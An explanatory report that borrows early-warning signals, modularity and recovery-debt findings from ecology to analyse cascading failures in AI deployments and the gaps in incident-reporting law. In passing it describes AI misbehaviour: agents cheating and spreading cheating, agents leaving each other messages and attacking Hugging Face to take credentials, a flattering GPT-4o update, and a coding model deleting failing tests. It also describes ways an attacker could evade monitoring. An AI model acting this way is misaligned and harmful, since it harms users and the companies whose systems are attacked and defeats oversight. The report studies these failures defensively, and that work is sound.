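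The experiment shows that stopping the nutrients at that point was early enough. It is weaker evidence for the value of the warning, because the team had no comparison lake in which they stopped the nutrients at an arbitrary date. The quick recovery also suggests that this lake had not entered a state with strong hysteresis, so the result may not apply to collapses that are hard to reverse.

A warning signal can also appear without a collapse. When researchers fertilised a lake whose water was stained dark, its autocorrelation rose significantly but no bloom followed.

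### Nine lakes without an experiment

Lake managers seldom have a control lake or readings every five minutes. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on plankton counts from nine lakes, the sort of records that managers do have. They sorted the counts into 44 series that led up to a critical transition (an abrupt shift with hysteresis, like the shallow lake's) and 242 that did not.

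Most indicators did no better than chance. The best method pooled information from several kinds of plankton and was right 71% of the time on yearly data and 59% on monthly data, but in both cases the margin of error included 50%. The classic method, applied to one kind of plankton at a time, was right only 29% of the time on yearly data. A machine-learning model caught 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it raised false alarms in 80% of the series that had none. With rescaled data, the same kind of model caught 12% and raised false alarms in 23%. Rescaling made the model less likely to raise an alarm but did little to help it distinguish series with a transition from those without one.

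Even these poor results are optimistic, because O'Brien and colleagues prepared the data for each method in the way that most helped it detect transitions.

One reason for the failures is that few of the lakes fitted the theory. Of 18 records of total plankton, with algae and zooplankton counted separately, only four met the tests for a critical transition. Each of the four came from a different lake, so in those lakes one level of the food web seems to have crossed a threshold while the other did not. This classification is a best guess, because observation alone can't establish what mechanism caused a shift.

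The lake records were also short, running for between 9 and 30 years. An estimate of λ from n readings has a standard error of about √[(1 − λ²)/n]. To tell a λ of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence, a researcher needs about 126 readings from each of two periods, which takes about 21 years of monthly counts or 252 years of yearly ones.

A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, still treats shallow lakes as the ecosystems where, in theory, the signals are most likely to work. It also describes flickering, in which a lake alternates between clear and murky water before it turns murky for good. Sediment from one lake showed flickering years before the final change. Flickering is easier to spot than a small rise in λ, but by the time it appears, the lake is already murky at times.

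### Why hindsight flatters a warning sign

Many of the best-known examples of early warning signals come from systems that researchers already knew had collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a mistake in criminal trials. A prosecutor may tell the jury that a defendant is almost certainly guilty because he matches a description that fits one person in a million. But in a city of several million people, several innocent residents would match it too.

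Researchers simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. Conditions stayed constant, so there was no approaching threshold to warn of, but 266 of 1,000 simulated populations still collapsed by chance. Many of those 266 had shown rising variance and autocorrelation shortly before they collapsed. Chance can bring a population down to the critical size only through a run of declines, which looks like slow recovery from a disturbance. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, a 2013 follow-up, found that large chance deviations can produce the same pattern even in populations that survive.

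A stricter method, which fitted a mathematical model of an approaching threshold, detected no false trend in any of the 266. Repeated experiments avoid the problem because they include the systems that did not collapse.

Histories of AI incidents usually leave those systems out. OpenAI's staff saw alerts in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face. How useful those alerts were as warnings depends on how many similar alerts were not followed by an attack, and investigating a single attack cannot establish that number.

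### Collapses that give no notice

The warning signals work only if the system approaches its threshold slowly compared with the time it takes to recover, and if the pull back to normal weakens on the way. Someone must also measure the right quantity often and accurately, and compare it with data from when the system was healthy or from a similar system, because a change in the noise can look like a change in λ.

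Many collapses fail the first of these conditions. The AI examples below are inferences.

| What causes the collapse | Why there is no reliable signal | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing about the system changes beforehand | Two rare faults happen to coincide |
| A sudden change in conditions | The system is healthy until the change | A provider replaces a model overnight |
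| Conditions that change too fast | The collapse arrives before enough readings do | An operator goes from 100 agents to 10,000 in a day |
| One very large shock | Small shocks still fade quickly | A government order withdraws a model |

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users belongs in the second row. Even a perfect record of the previous version's behavior would not have revealed the problem in advance, but a test of the new version could have. Signals of this kind therefore cannot replace tests before release.

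Researchers are trying to extend warnings to the third row, collapses that result from the speed of a change. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) presents a method for these, but tests it only on artificial data and simulations of an Atlantic ocean current, so how well it works in the field is not yet known.

### Tests on drones and simulated towns

Critical slowing down occurs in engineered systems. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a small drone 247 times with undamaged propellers or with 10% or 15% of a blade missing. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. At 10% it still followed its path almost perfectly, but the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds had begun to rise. An autocorrelation reading from the damaged drone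 was higher than one from the undamaged drone 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The drone's software hid the damage by compensating more strongly for it. Something similar could happen in an AI deployment if agents or staff quietly correct a growing number of faults. The final output would look normal while their spare capacity shrank. Van Beers and colleagues note that their method needs readings from a healthy drone for comparison and cannot measure how far away the threshold is.

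The closest test on a population of language models is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated small towns of GPT-4o agents. Each day the agents chose a factory to work in, used up some of their resources to stay alive, and could share with their neighbours or attack them. Some towns grew to a stable size, while others died out. The researchers then used instructions to remove one value, such as benevolence, from half the agents.

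For each version of the town, they estimated a safety margin, the gap between the stable population and the tipping point below which the town tends to collapse. They also measured the day-to-day autocorrelation of the population. The last column below applies the formula for λ to their figures.

| Value removed from half the agents | Safety margin, in agents | Autocorrelation | Days for a shock to fade to 37% |
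|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 |

The towns with smaller margins recovered more slowly, as the theory predicts. But four towns would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and some of the gaps between them are small. Each figure comes from 5,320 pairs of readings, so sampling error alone is about 0.002, and the difference between 0.985 and 0.989 may not be real. The towns also started with between 3 and 33 agents, and part of the autocorrelation probably comes from their growth towards a stable size.

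More importantly, Zhang and colleagues compared versions of a town, using only runs that had not collapsed. An operator would need to watch one town deteriorate and predict its collapse, which they did not do. It is also doubtful how closely such towns resemble anything real. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations.

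Another kind of warning comes from checking an agent's beliefs directly. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) gave single agents puzzles that required keeping track of rooms, containers and objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five things to track and never with 20 or more. In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the boundary between success and failure, across three kinds of task and two models, the agent's picture of the world went wrong before its first invalid action. The typical lead was two steps, too short for a person to react but long enough for an automatic stop.

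This result has the same weakness as the histories Boettiger and Hastings criticised, because its figures cover only runs that failed. They don't show how often an agent briefly loses track and still succeeds. The check also requires the true state of the world at every step, which companies usually don't have outside a simulator.

### Which AI data could carry a signal?

The nearest AI counterpart to λ is the time a deployment takes to recover after a fix. Many firms can already see when an error rate jumps and when it returns to normal. If the backlog from a five-minute tool outage clears in two hours in January but takes six hours in June, the deployment probably has less spare capacity. An operator can also measure recovery without waiting for an accident, by switching off a noncritical tool for five minutes every week.

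At this scale, an operator could take a reading every minute and collect 126 in about two hours, whereas monthly lake counts would take more than ten years. This works only if the quantity has time to change between readings. Establishing a baseline is harder, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and the operator has to relearn what healthy behaviour looks like after each release. Harder tasks or an absent engineer could also slow recovery, so comparing the deployment with a similar one would help as much as the second lake did.

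The formula fits best when misbehaviour spreads between agents. If a few agents start to cheat on their own in each round, and each leads R others on average to cheat in the next, the number of cheating agents follows the lake's equation with R in place of λ. As R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average incident grows from 2 agents to 10, and the time a burst of cheating takes to fade to about a third of its size grows from 1.4 rounds to 9.5. Incidents that keep getting longer and larger would therefore suggest that cheating is close to sustaining itself. This warning sign works if R rises gradually, for example because a firm adds agents to a shared record month by month. There would be no such warning if one discovery changed R within hours, as probably happened when OpenAI's agents turned on Hugging Face.

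Near misses, meaning faults that only the last barrier caught, are an appealing warning sign because they are more common than disasters. But their count may rise either because the earlier barriers have weakened or because people have become better at noticing or reporting near misses. A firm could tell which by planting the same number of harmless faults each week and recording which barrier stops each one. If more of the planted faults reach the last barrier, the earlier barriers have weakened.

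Two other candidate indicators measure exposure to a shared failure. The first is how often deployments make errors on the same tasks, which a researcher could track by giving them the same questions every month. The second is the concentration of suppliers, commonly measured by adding up the squares of their market shares. A market with five equal suppliers scores 0.2, while a market with one supplier at 60% and four at 10% each scores 0.4. A rise in either indicator means that a shared failure would hit more deployments at once, but it does not show that such a failure is near.

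Most of the measurements don't exist for society as a whole. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) describes the same problem in science, which may be losing public trust and the ability to check its own results while its output keeps growing. The paper argues that researchers must build and validate early-warning indicators for science and cannot assume that ecology's will work. It adds that ecological models don't include an adversary who studies the system and targets its weak points. An attacker who knew which error rate a platform monitored could keep that rate steady until the last moment.

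### How a good indicator gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a platform monitors 1,000 deployments, ten of which will suffer a serious cascade this year. Its indicator detects 90% of approaching cascades and raises no alarm in 90% of the deployments where none is coming, which is better than any indicator did in the nine lakes. It flags nine of the ten deployments in danger but also 99 of the other 990, so only nine of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are true.

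A detector with the same rates as the machine-learning model that caught 92% of the lake transitions would raise about 801 alarms, nine of them true, which is barely better than choosing deployments at random.

An indicator may still be useful when only one in twelve of its alarms is true, provided that responding does little harm. A platform could delay a software update for an hour 108 times to prevent nine cascades. Suspending a bank's payments for 99 false alarms, however, would probably do more harm than the cascades. A second indicator helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Acting only when both give an alarm would catch about eight of the ten cascades with about ten false alarms, so nearly half the alarms would be true. If both indicators rely on the same model to read the same logs, most of that improvement will disappear.

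A true alarm can also look false in the record, because an operator who acts on it may prevent the cascade. Pace's team could tell the difference because they let the bloom happen in another lake.

### What incident reports will supply

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are mainly meant to tell governments about serious harm. Searching for warning signs of a collapse requires different data.

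California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary each year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the usual deadline at 72 hours.

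The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Serious incidents include serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The act also requires reporting on high-risk products built on AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, and those reports could reveal failures at the scale of deployments. But EU lawmakers have postponed the main rules for those products.

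These reports should give governments dates, causes and descriptions of the worst events. If several developers report similar failures within days of each other, officials could look for a shared cause that no single company would see. Annual summaries with the names removed would be much less useful to outside researchers, who need exact times to tell whether the failures had a shared cause or one failure spread.

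None of the three laws requires regular figures on recovery times, near misses or the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Estimating R requires data on small incidents that affected one or two agents, and most of those fall below every reporting threshold. Using a database of serious incidents to test warning signs would also repeat the prosecutor's mistake, because it contains only the systems that failed. To find out whether a warning sign works, regulators would have to collect the same measurements from firms that had an uneventful year.

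## Where can a cascade be stopped, and what lets a system recover?

Dividing a system into groups with few links between them has the best experimental support of any measure for stopping a cascade. It has contained damage in the laboratory and on a rocky shore. But groups also help each other through these links, so a system that contains failures well may achieve less when nothing is failing and recover more slowly after a failure. For AI, the evidence comes mostly from small experiments and a few real incidents.

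### Springtails and seaweed

Ecologists suggested in the 1970s that modular systems would contain damage better, but experimental evidence was lacking for decades (Sales-Pardo, *The Importance of Being Modular*, 2017). *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz and colleagues, 2017) provided some from an experiment with springtails, tiny arthropods that live in soil. The springtails lived in patches grouped into modules and moved freely between linked patches. The researchers sharply reduced the population of one patch and measured how far the effect spread.

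In highly modular networks, the damage did not spread beyond the module where it began. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), an early report on the experiment, compares patches that were the same number of steps from the damage. Those in the damaged module ended up with fewer animals than those in other modules, so distance alone cannot explain the containment.

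In a simulation of the same system, more modular networks held fewer animals in total when undisturbed, but even a small local disturbance was enough to offset that disadvantage. The evidence for this disadvantage is weaker than the evidence for containment, because the 2014 report compared real networks of equal size and did not find that the more modular ones held fewer animals.

*Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks* (Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues, 2025) tested in the field whether modularity limits the spread of a disturbance. The researchers created three networks of seaweed plots, each with three modules, and joined the plots with strips of thinned seaweed. They cleared four plots in one module of each network so that low algal turf could grow there and spread along the strips. According to an unsigned summary of the paper, the plots were 30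 centimetres wide and the team followed them for five summers, during which turf cover on the cleared plots rose from about 30% to 70%. The turf spread mainly to uncleared plots in the same module as the cleared ones.

All three networks in the field trial were modular, so the trial alone cannot show that less modular ones would have done worse. The evidence for that comes from a computer model, in which turf spread further through random networks. The summary also reports that plots further from the damage were not clearly better protected, although theory had predicted they would be. The researchers attributed this to waves and other disturbances at the networks' edges.

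Distance creates some modularity in nature. *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks* found that networks of habitats spread across a landscape are generally modular. Distance hardly affects software agents, which suggests that their operators have to create the modules deliberately.

### When separation pays for itself

Suppose a firm runs 100 agents, and each agent affected by a spreading fault loses a week's work. If all the agents are linked, the firm loses 100 agent-weeks in one incident. If it divides them into ten equal groups and the fault stays in one, it loses ten. The 90 agent-weeks saved are about 1.7% of the agents' total work for the year. With one incident a year, separation is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the agents' output by less than 1.7%. With one incident a month, that limit rises to almost 21%.

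This assumes that the fault stays in its group, which depends on how quickly someone repairs it. Suppose an affected group passes the fault to another group once every 20 days on average. If a repair takes two days, each affected group passes the fault to an average of 0.1 others, and it dies out. If a repair takes 40 days, each passes it to an average of two others, and it keeps spreading even though the barriers between the groups haven't changed.

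*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a more general condition for errors that spread among AI agents:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Here s(t) describes how far each agent is affected in round t, and A records which agents receive work from which others. β is how readily an agent adopts an error it receives, and δ is how quickly affected agents recover. I is the identity matrix, which carries each agent's own state forward. An error grows at first if

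β × ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius, is the factor by which the pattern of links multiplies a small disturbance in each round. An operator can therefore make agents less receptive to errors, change the links, or speed up correction. In the examples below, β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5.

| Arrangement | ρ(A) | β × ρ(A) | What happens to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents that all exchange work | 9 | 0.9 | It grows |
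| Two separate groups of five | 4 | 0.4 | It fades |
| The same two groups with one link between them | 4.24 | 0.42 | It fades |
| One coordinator that exchanges work with nine others | 3 | 0.3 | It fades |

Modules need not be completely sealed off from each other. In the third row, one link between the groups barely changes the result, and it lets them share useful work. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes earlier research on real language models that similarly found that moderately sparse networks can suppress errors and still preserve useful information.

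The condition does not cover faults that agents produce independently, such as the first-round cheating in Vaid's live teams. Separating the agents would not have prevented that cheating, but removing the sentence in their instructions that invited it probably would have prevented most of it.

### Matching the measure to the stage

The measures below are inferences from ecology and from the AI failures described earlier. Stage 1 is the first fault, stage 2 is spread within a deployment, stage 3 is spread between deployments, and stage 4 is feedback with wider society.

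| Measure | Where it acts | Main cost | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting instructions that invite a fault | Stage 1 | Someone has to find them first | Strong for cheating, from controlled experiments |
| Separating groups of agents | Stages 2 and 3 | Less cooperation | Some, from small networks |
| Protecting the most connected units | Stages 2 and 3 | Delays for everyone who depends on them | Indirect, from simulated conventions and one incident |
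| Cutting shared channels | Stages 2 and 3 | Agents lose useful tools and information | Mixed, from OpenAI's July incident |
| Varying models | Shared causes, and stage 2 | More systems to maintain, and sometimes weaker models | Modest gains in tests |
| Delaying releases | Shared causes, and stage 3 | Repairs also arrive later | Indirect, from the GPT-4o update |
| Preparing narrow shutdowns | Stage 4 | Controls that a provider may never use | One case, in which Anthropic had to cut off everyone |
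| Attending to slow variables | All stages | Continuous spending with no visible return | Evidence of the problem, but not of a remedy |

**The most connected units.** A network in which one coordinator exchanges work with 100 other agents has a ρ(A) of √100, or 10, although the average agent has only about two links. Removing one of the other agents lowers ρ(A) to 9.95, while isolating the coordinator lowers it to zero. Isolation would also stop the work, so a firm would more likely check what reaches the coordinator. If those checks stop three quarters of the errors, error growth through the network halves.

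In simulations, a far smaller minority of agents could overturn a convention when they held the best-connected positions. The July attack on Hugging Face faded after its main coordinators stopped running, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the coordinators mattered.

**Shared channels.** Rebuilding OpenAI's store did not stop its agents from leaving messages there, which suggests that cutting a channel works best before training has made its use a habit. A channel can also be restricted without being cut off entirely. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a message becomes unsafe when it carries more trust, authority or access than the sender should have, not merely because it passes between agents. For example, an agent could use another agent's report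 as evidence without treating its contents as orders.

A survey of the field suggests that giving agents separate memories and limited privileges may be more durable than filtering for suspicious text, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result. It also finds that researchers have studied separation between agents less systematically than attacks that arrive through users or web pages.

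Earlier tests found that adding a second model protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Using different models can do more to stop agents from copying a fault from each other. Suppose R is 1.5 among identical agents, and a firm replaces half of them, chosen at random, with a model that never copies the fault. R falls to 0.75 and outbreaks die out. But a model that resists one fault may readily copy another, so the firm would have to know which fault was coming or use several different models.

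A gradual release exposes fewer people to a bad update each day, but it also produces fewer complaints each day. Suppose a bad update leads to one complaint for every 10,000 user-days, and the company needs 1,000 complaints to be convinced there is a fault. The company will then discover the fault after 10 million user-days of exposure, however many people receive the update first.

Releasing an update to fewer users first reduces exposure after the fault is discovered. If withdrawal takes two days, a full release adds 200 million user-days, for a total of 210 million, while a release to 1% of users adds 2 million, for a total of 12 million. But with the smaller release, discovering the fault takes ten days instead of about two and a half hours. An update to a flattering chatbot can wait that long, but a fix for a security hole that attackers already know about probably cannot. The benefit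 also disappears if a company counts approval ratings instead of complaints, as OpenAI partly did in its trial of the GPT-4o update.

Slow variables, such as reviewer capacity and staff skill, have to be addressed before a failure, just as a forest has to be thinned before a fire. A firm could keep enough reviewers for the volume of code its agents write, or have staff do some of the work without AI every month. The fall in Polish doctors' detection rates is a reason to try regular practice without AI, but that study did not test whether such practice prevents the loss. In any year without a failure, spending on these measures looks like waste, much as modularity did in the undisturbed springtail simulation.

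### What is missing while a system recovers

Stopping a cascade does not restore what it has already damaged. *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, 2017) measured how much is missing from ecosystems while they recover. It pooled 348 studies covering 3,035 plots in forests, grasslands, wetlands, rivers, lakes and the sea. Each study compared a recovering site with its earlier state or with a similar undisturbed site.

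| What they measured | Average shortfall during recovery |
|---|---|
| Number of organisms | 46–51% |
| Diversity of species | 27–33% |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% |

It is easy to misread these figures as the amount still missing at the end. The recovery debt is the area between the normal level and the actual level over the whole period:

average shortfall = 1 − (average level during recovery / normal level)

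If a bird population falls to 20% of normal and climbs steadily to 80% over 20 years, its average shortfall over that period is 50%, although only 20% of the birds are missing at the end. An ecosystem can have a large average shortfall during recovery and still recover completely.

The method may also overstate some debts. About 36% of the measurements began above the normal level, and Moreno-Mateos and colleagues counted the excess as damage. That makes sense for a lake choked with algae, but is less clearly right for a clearing that briefly holds more plants than the old forest did. The researchers also warn that results differed greatly between studies, and most studies did not report how variable their measurements were.

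*Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, a 2009 synthesis of 240 studies, reports more hopeful results. It found that even badly damaged ecosystems can be restored, and that recovery can be much faster than the centuries or millennia some people had predicted. The two findings are compatible, since a lake that recovers in 15 years has recovered quickly compared with those predictions but was still degraded in the meantime.

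The type of damage mattered more consistently than the type of ecosystem. After 11 years, former mines still had some of the largest shortfalls, at 32–45% for diversity and 39–62% for carbon. Sites hit by hurricanes had the smallest shortfalls in diversity, carbon and nitrogen after only two to seven years. A likely reason is that a hurricane knocks down trees but leaves the soil, roots and seeds, so it mostly resets fast variables. Mining also removes the soil, which destroys slow variables.

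### A reef that recovered without its neighbours

In panarchy theory, "remember" means that larger, slower systems shape the renewal of smaller ones. Coral reefs seemed to fit this, because ecologists thought that a badly damaged reef depended on larvae from healthy reefs nearby. Scott Reef, about 250 kilometres off north-western Australia, tested that belief when extreme heat bleached its corals in 1998, because it had few if any neighbours close enough to supply larvae. *Remote reefs can be tougher than they look* (2013), from the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), puts the loss at around 80% of the reef's coral cover.

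Gilmour, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Recovery of an isolated coral reef system following severe disturbance*, found that coral cover rose from 9% to 44% within 12 years, although early projections suggested that recovery would take decades. The supply of larvae was 94% below normal for the six years after the disturbance. Surviving colonies grew first, and once they matured they produced many young corals.

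The reef thus recovered from its own survivors if we count all of Scott Reef, a group of three reefs, as one system. *Resilience to periodic disturbances and the long-term genetic stability in Acropora coral* (Thomas, Şahin and colleagues, 2024) found that heat and storms damaged some sites much less than others, and that larvae from the less damaged sites reseeded the rest. The number of adult corals predicted the supply of larvae well across the whole group, but poorly at a single site. Genetic tests also showed that corals from different sites were mixing freely.

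At least as far as larvae are concerned, renewal therefore depended on a larger scale at one site but not for the group as a whole. The clean water around Scott Reef, which the researchers think helped the young corals survive, may also count as a larger, slower influence in panarchy's terms. But if outside larvae count as "remember" when they arrive, and clean water counts when they don't, almost any recovery would support the theory. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that a damaged place needs survivors within reach, conditions in which they can grow, and enough time.

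Recovery cannot always rely on survivors. *Recruitment Drives Spatial Variation in Recovery Rates of Resilient Coral Reefs* describes Moorea, an island in French Polynesia, where few corals survived an outbreak of coral-eating starfish. The reefs recovered faster where more young corals settled, and regrowth of the survivors contributed little.

Reefs may not have enough time to recover between disturbances. Coral cover that rises from 9% to 44% in 12 years grows by an average of about 14% a year. At that rate, a reef that loses three quarters of its coral needs about ten and a half years to regain it. Major disturbances used to strike reefs about once every ten years but now strike every five or six, according to AIMS's *Australia's reefs follow trend of global coral cover decline* (2026).

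If each disturbance killed three quarters of the coral, a reef would only double its cover before the next one, and its peak cover would fall from 44% to about 23%, then to about 12%. Scott Reef has so far done better, recovering from a second bleaching in 2016 that was about as severe as the first. The report does not yet include all the damage from the bleaching of 2024 and 2025.

### Links that carry both help and damage

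The larvae that reseeded Scott Reef travelled along routes that could also have carried a disease, but cutting such routes has its own risks. In a laboratory experiment, *Connectivity, non-random extinction and ecosystem function in experimental metacommunities* (Staddon, Lindo and colleagues, 2010) found that isolation alone drove the largest predators extinct. *Exotic Plant Infestation Is Associated with Decreased Modularity* similarly argues that if modules in a network of plants and pollinators have too few links between them, species elsewhere cannot rescue a module that is failing. It suggests that there may be a best level of modularity, which probably varies with how harsh and changeable the environment is, but its one-year study could not test that.

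Isolation also does not protect against a shared driver. Scott Reef's distance from the coast protected it from pollution and other chronic human pressures, but not from the heat of 1998, which did not have to spread from another reef to reach it.

Letting help through a link while blocking damage is easier in software than in the sea, because an operator can decide what the link carries, in which direction and when. For example, a database copy that updates every second protects against a broken disk, but it also picks up an agent's false entry a second later. A copy that lags by a week, and that the agents cannot alter, is still free of the false entry if someone notices the fault within that week.

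The lag therefore has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o in about three days, but its agents had been leaving messages for one another for weeks before the July attack. A firm whose only copy was a week old could have recovered from a fault like GPT-4o's but not from one like the agents' messages. Keeping several copies of different ages takes more storage but avoids having to guess how long the lag should be.

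### Getting an AI service running again

The nearest AI counterpart to a surviving coral colony is a backup that can do the job when the main system cannot, most obviously an old model version. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within about a day because an earlier version was ready to replace it, and Anthropic's customers could move to Claude Opus 4.8 in June.

Switching back to the old version of a model works only if the provider still runs it and the firm's own software still works with it. An operator could check both by sending one task in a hundred to the old version every week. The old version may also have known security flaws, or share the new one's fault if both were trained on the same data.

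Keeping a few people who can still do the work can greatly shorten recovery, even if they can handle only a small share of it. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a day, and its AI agents can process up to 1,100. After a three-day outage, 3,000 claims are waiting, and the agents' spare capacity of 100 a day clears them in 30 days. Now suppose the office has kept five people who can each process 40 claims a day, which together is a fifth of the normal work. Only 2,400 claims are waiting when the agents return. The people and agents can then process 300 more claims a day than arrive, so they clear the backlog in eight days instead of 30.

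An independent supplier can replace far more capacity, provided that it has some to spare. If two equal suppliers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other faces demand for 140%. With *n* equal suppliers, the rest can absorb the loss of one only if all of them normally run at no more than

(n − 1)/n

of capacity. That is 50% for two suppliers and 80% for five, so having more suppliers makes reserve capacity cheaper. It also means that a firm's successful test of its backup supplier on an ordinary day doesn't prove much. In a large outage, thousands of other firms would switch at the same time. Reserved capacity would solve that problem for the firms that had paid for it, but not for the others.

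### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores an earlier version of a model or its data. Jing and colleagues point out that this is much harder when agents share a memory. Suppose one agent writes a false note at nine in the morning. By noon, 40 agents have read it and 12 have written notes that rely on it. Deleting only the first note leaves the other 12 in place, while deleting everything written since nine also removes the morning's valid work.

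If the system recorded which notes each agent had used, an operator could delete only the false note and the notes that depended on it. Jing and colleagues recommend keeping these records and dividing memory into separate parts, so that a fault contaminates less of it. They also want tests of cascading failures to measure whether a system can recover after its shared memory has been corrupted, since most current tests focus on a single point of attack.

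Some damage occurs outside the system, where fixing the system can't undo it. Hugging Face could replace the credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, but it could not reverse the exposure of its private source code. If X restricted Grok's image editing, people would still have the copies they had already saved. It is best to intervene before such actions take effect. Jing and colleagues suggest making actions reversible where possible and checking high-impact ones beforehand.

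A short delay can serve the same purpose. If a monitor detects 90% of wrongful payments within an hour, holding every payment for an hour lets a bank cancel most of them without needing to recover the money. Every honest customer also has to wait, so the delay makes more sense for large transfers than for groceries.

Restoring old software doesn't reverse changes in a system's slow variables, such as staffing. A firm can reinstall last year's model in an afternoon, but if the employees who used to check its work have left, the firm still lacks their oversight. A new model trained on the faulty one's output may also keep some of its traits after the original has gone.

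The recovery debt can measure losses that a restart time would miss. Suppose one firm's service stops completely for a day and then works normally, so the firm loses one day of output. Another firm restarts within an hour but runs at 80% for the next 30 days while staff check and correct its records. It loses six days of output, even though its incident report would show a faster recovery.

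## What does a cross-scale view find that testing at one scale misses?

Most AI safety work examines one scale at a time. Before releasing a model, its developer tests it on sets of questions and tasks, and experts try to make it misbehave. Many developers also publish a safety framework that sets out the safeguards they will add once a model reaches a given level of capability. At the scale of a deployment, auditors check a finished product, for example by watching people use it or comparing it with legal requirements.

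Testing at one scale can reveal both flaws and their causes. If a coding model deletes a failing test in one run in a thousand, a developer who runs it a few thousand times will probably see the flaw, and one fix to the model can then protect every product built on it. Researchers can also find causes by studying one part while holding the rest fixed. Vaid changed one feature of agents' shared record at a time and so learned what makes them cheat.

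Experts rate such measures highly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures, and three stood out. Two of them, risk assessments and outside audits of models, take place before release. The third, reporting incidents and sharing security information, can span more than one scale. The survey recorded opinions about what would work and did not test the measures themselves.

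### When every part passes its test

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that testing models and finished products still leaves what lies between them untested. Their example is an imaginary mental-health chatbot for employees. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, and a company database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service reads all of this and classifies it as a mental-health crisis. The company's server therefore sends a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's moment of stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report.

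Neumann and Singh call this a component cascade, because the effects of the parts build on one another. No part needs to be faulty. Suppose the crisis detector's maker honestly reports that it wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000 when the input is the message alone, but the rate is one in 50 when the input also includes the late nights. In a company where 5,000 employees each write once a week, false cases would rise from five a week to 100.

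The same events also form a stakeholder cascade, in which different organisations control different parts and none sees the whole sequence. The detector's maker may not know about the database, and the employer may not know how the detector produces its results. When the employee complains, each organisation can point to a part that works as intended.

An audit of the finished chatbot could find the 100 false cases. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that such audits may detect an effect like this without identifying its cause. The employer could identify the cause by switching off the database and running the test again, but this gets harder as products gain components. Ten components that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. Testing the 45 possible pairs is practical and would expose the chatbot's problem, but it would miss a problem that occurs only when three components are combined.

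A cascade, as Neumann and Singh use the term, can happen entirely inside one deployment, so their argument supports testing assembled products more than it supports looking across scales. They also argue from examples and do not measure how often audits miss such effects.

### From one product to whole institutions

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, look further out and describe four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

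- **Single model:** many services depend on one model, so a bias in it distorts hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- **Multiple models:** several models fail in step, for example when trading systems with similar training data amplify a market fall.
- **Model and platform:** a platform amplifies what a model produces. Hacker and colleagues call Grok's sexualised images on X a nearly perfect example.
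- **Model and institution:** an institution builds a model's errors into its decisions, as when police assign patrols using a system that learned from biased records.

The levels are a useful checklist of what to examine together, but they do not explain how a failure spreads. The multiple-model level includes both models that fail together because they are alike and agents that lead one another into error, even though the two problems need different remedies.

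Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make the most general case for looking beyond single models in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They argue that AI systems and their surroundings contain many interacting parts, and that such systems are prone to feedback loops and cascades, so testing the parts cannot reliably predict rare, very large failures. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI system runs the water supply that cools the data centres AI depends on.

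Complexity alone does not show that testing at one scale fails, because that depends on how strongly a system's parts are linked. Kolt and colleagues take their definition of a complex system from Simon's 1962 paper, which also argues that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact only weakly. This is the best justification for studying one part at a time. Kolt and colleagues accept that AI systems with few connections probably pose less severe risks.

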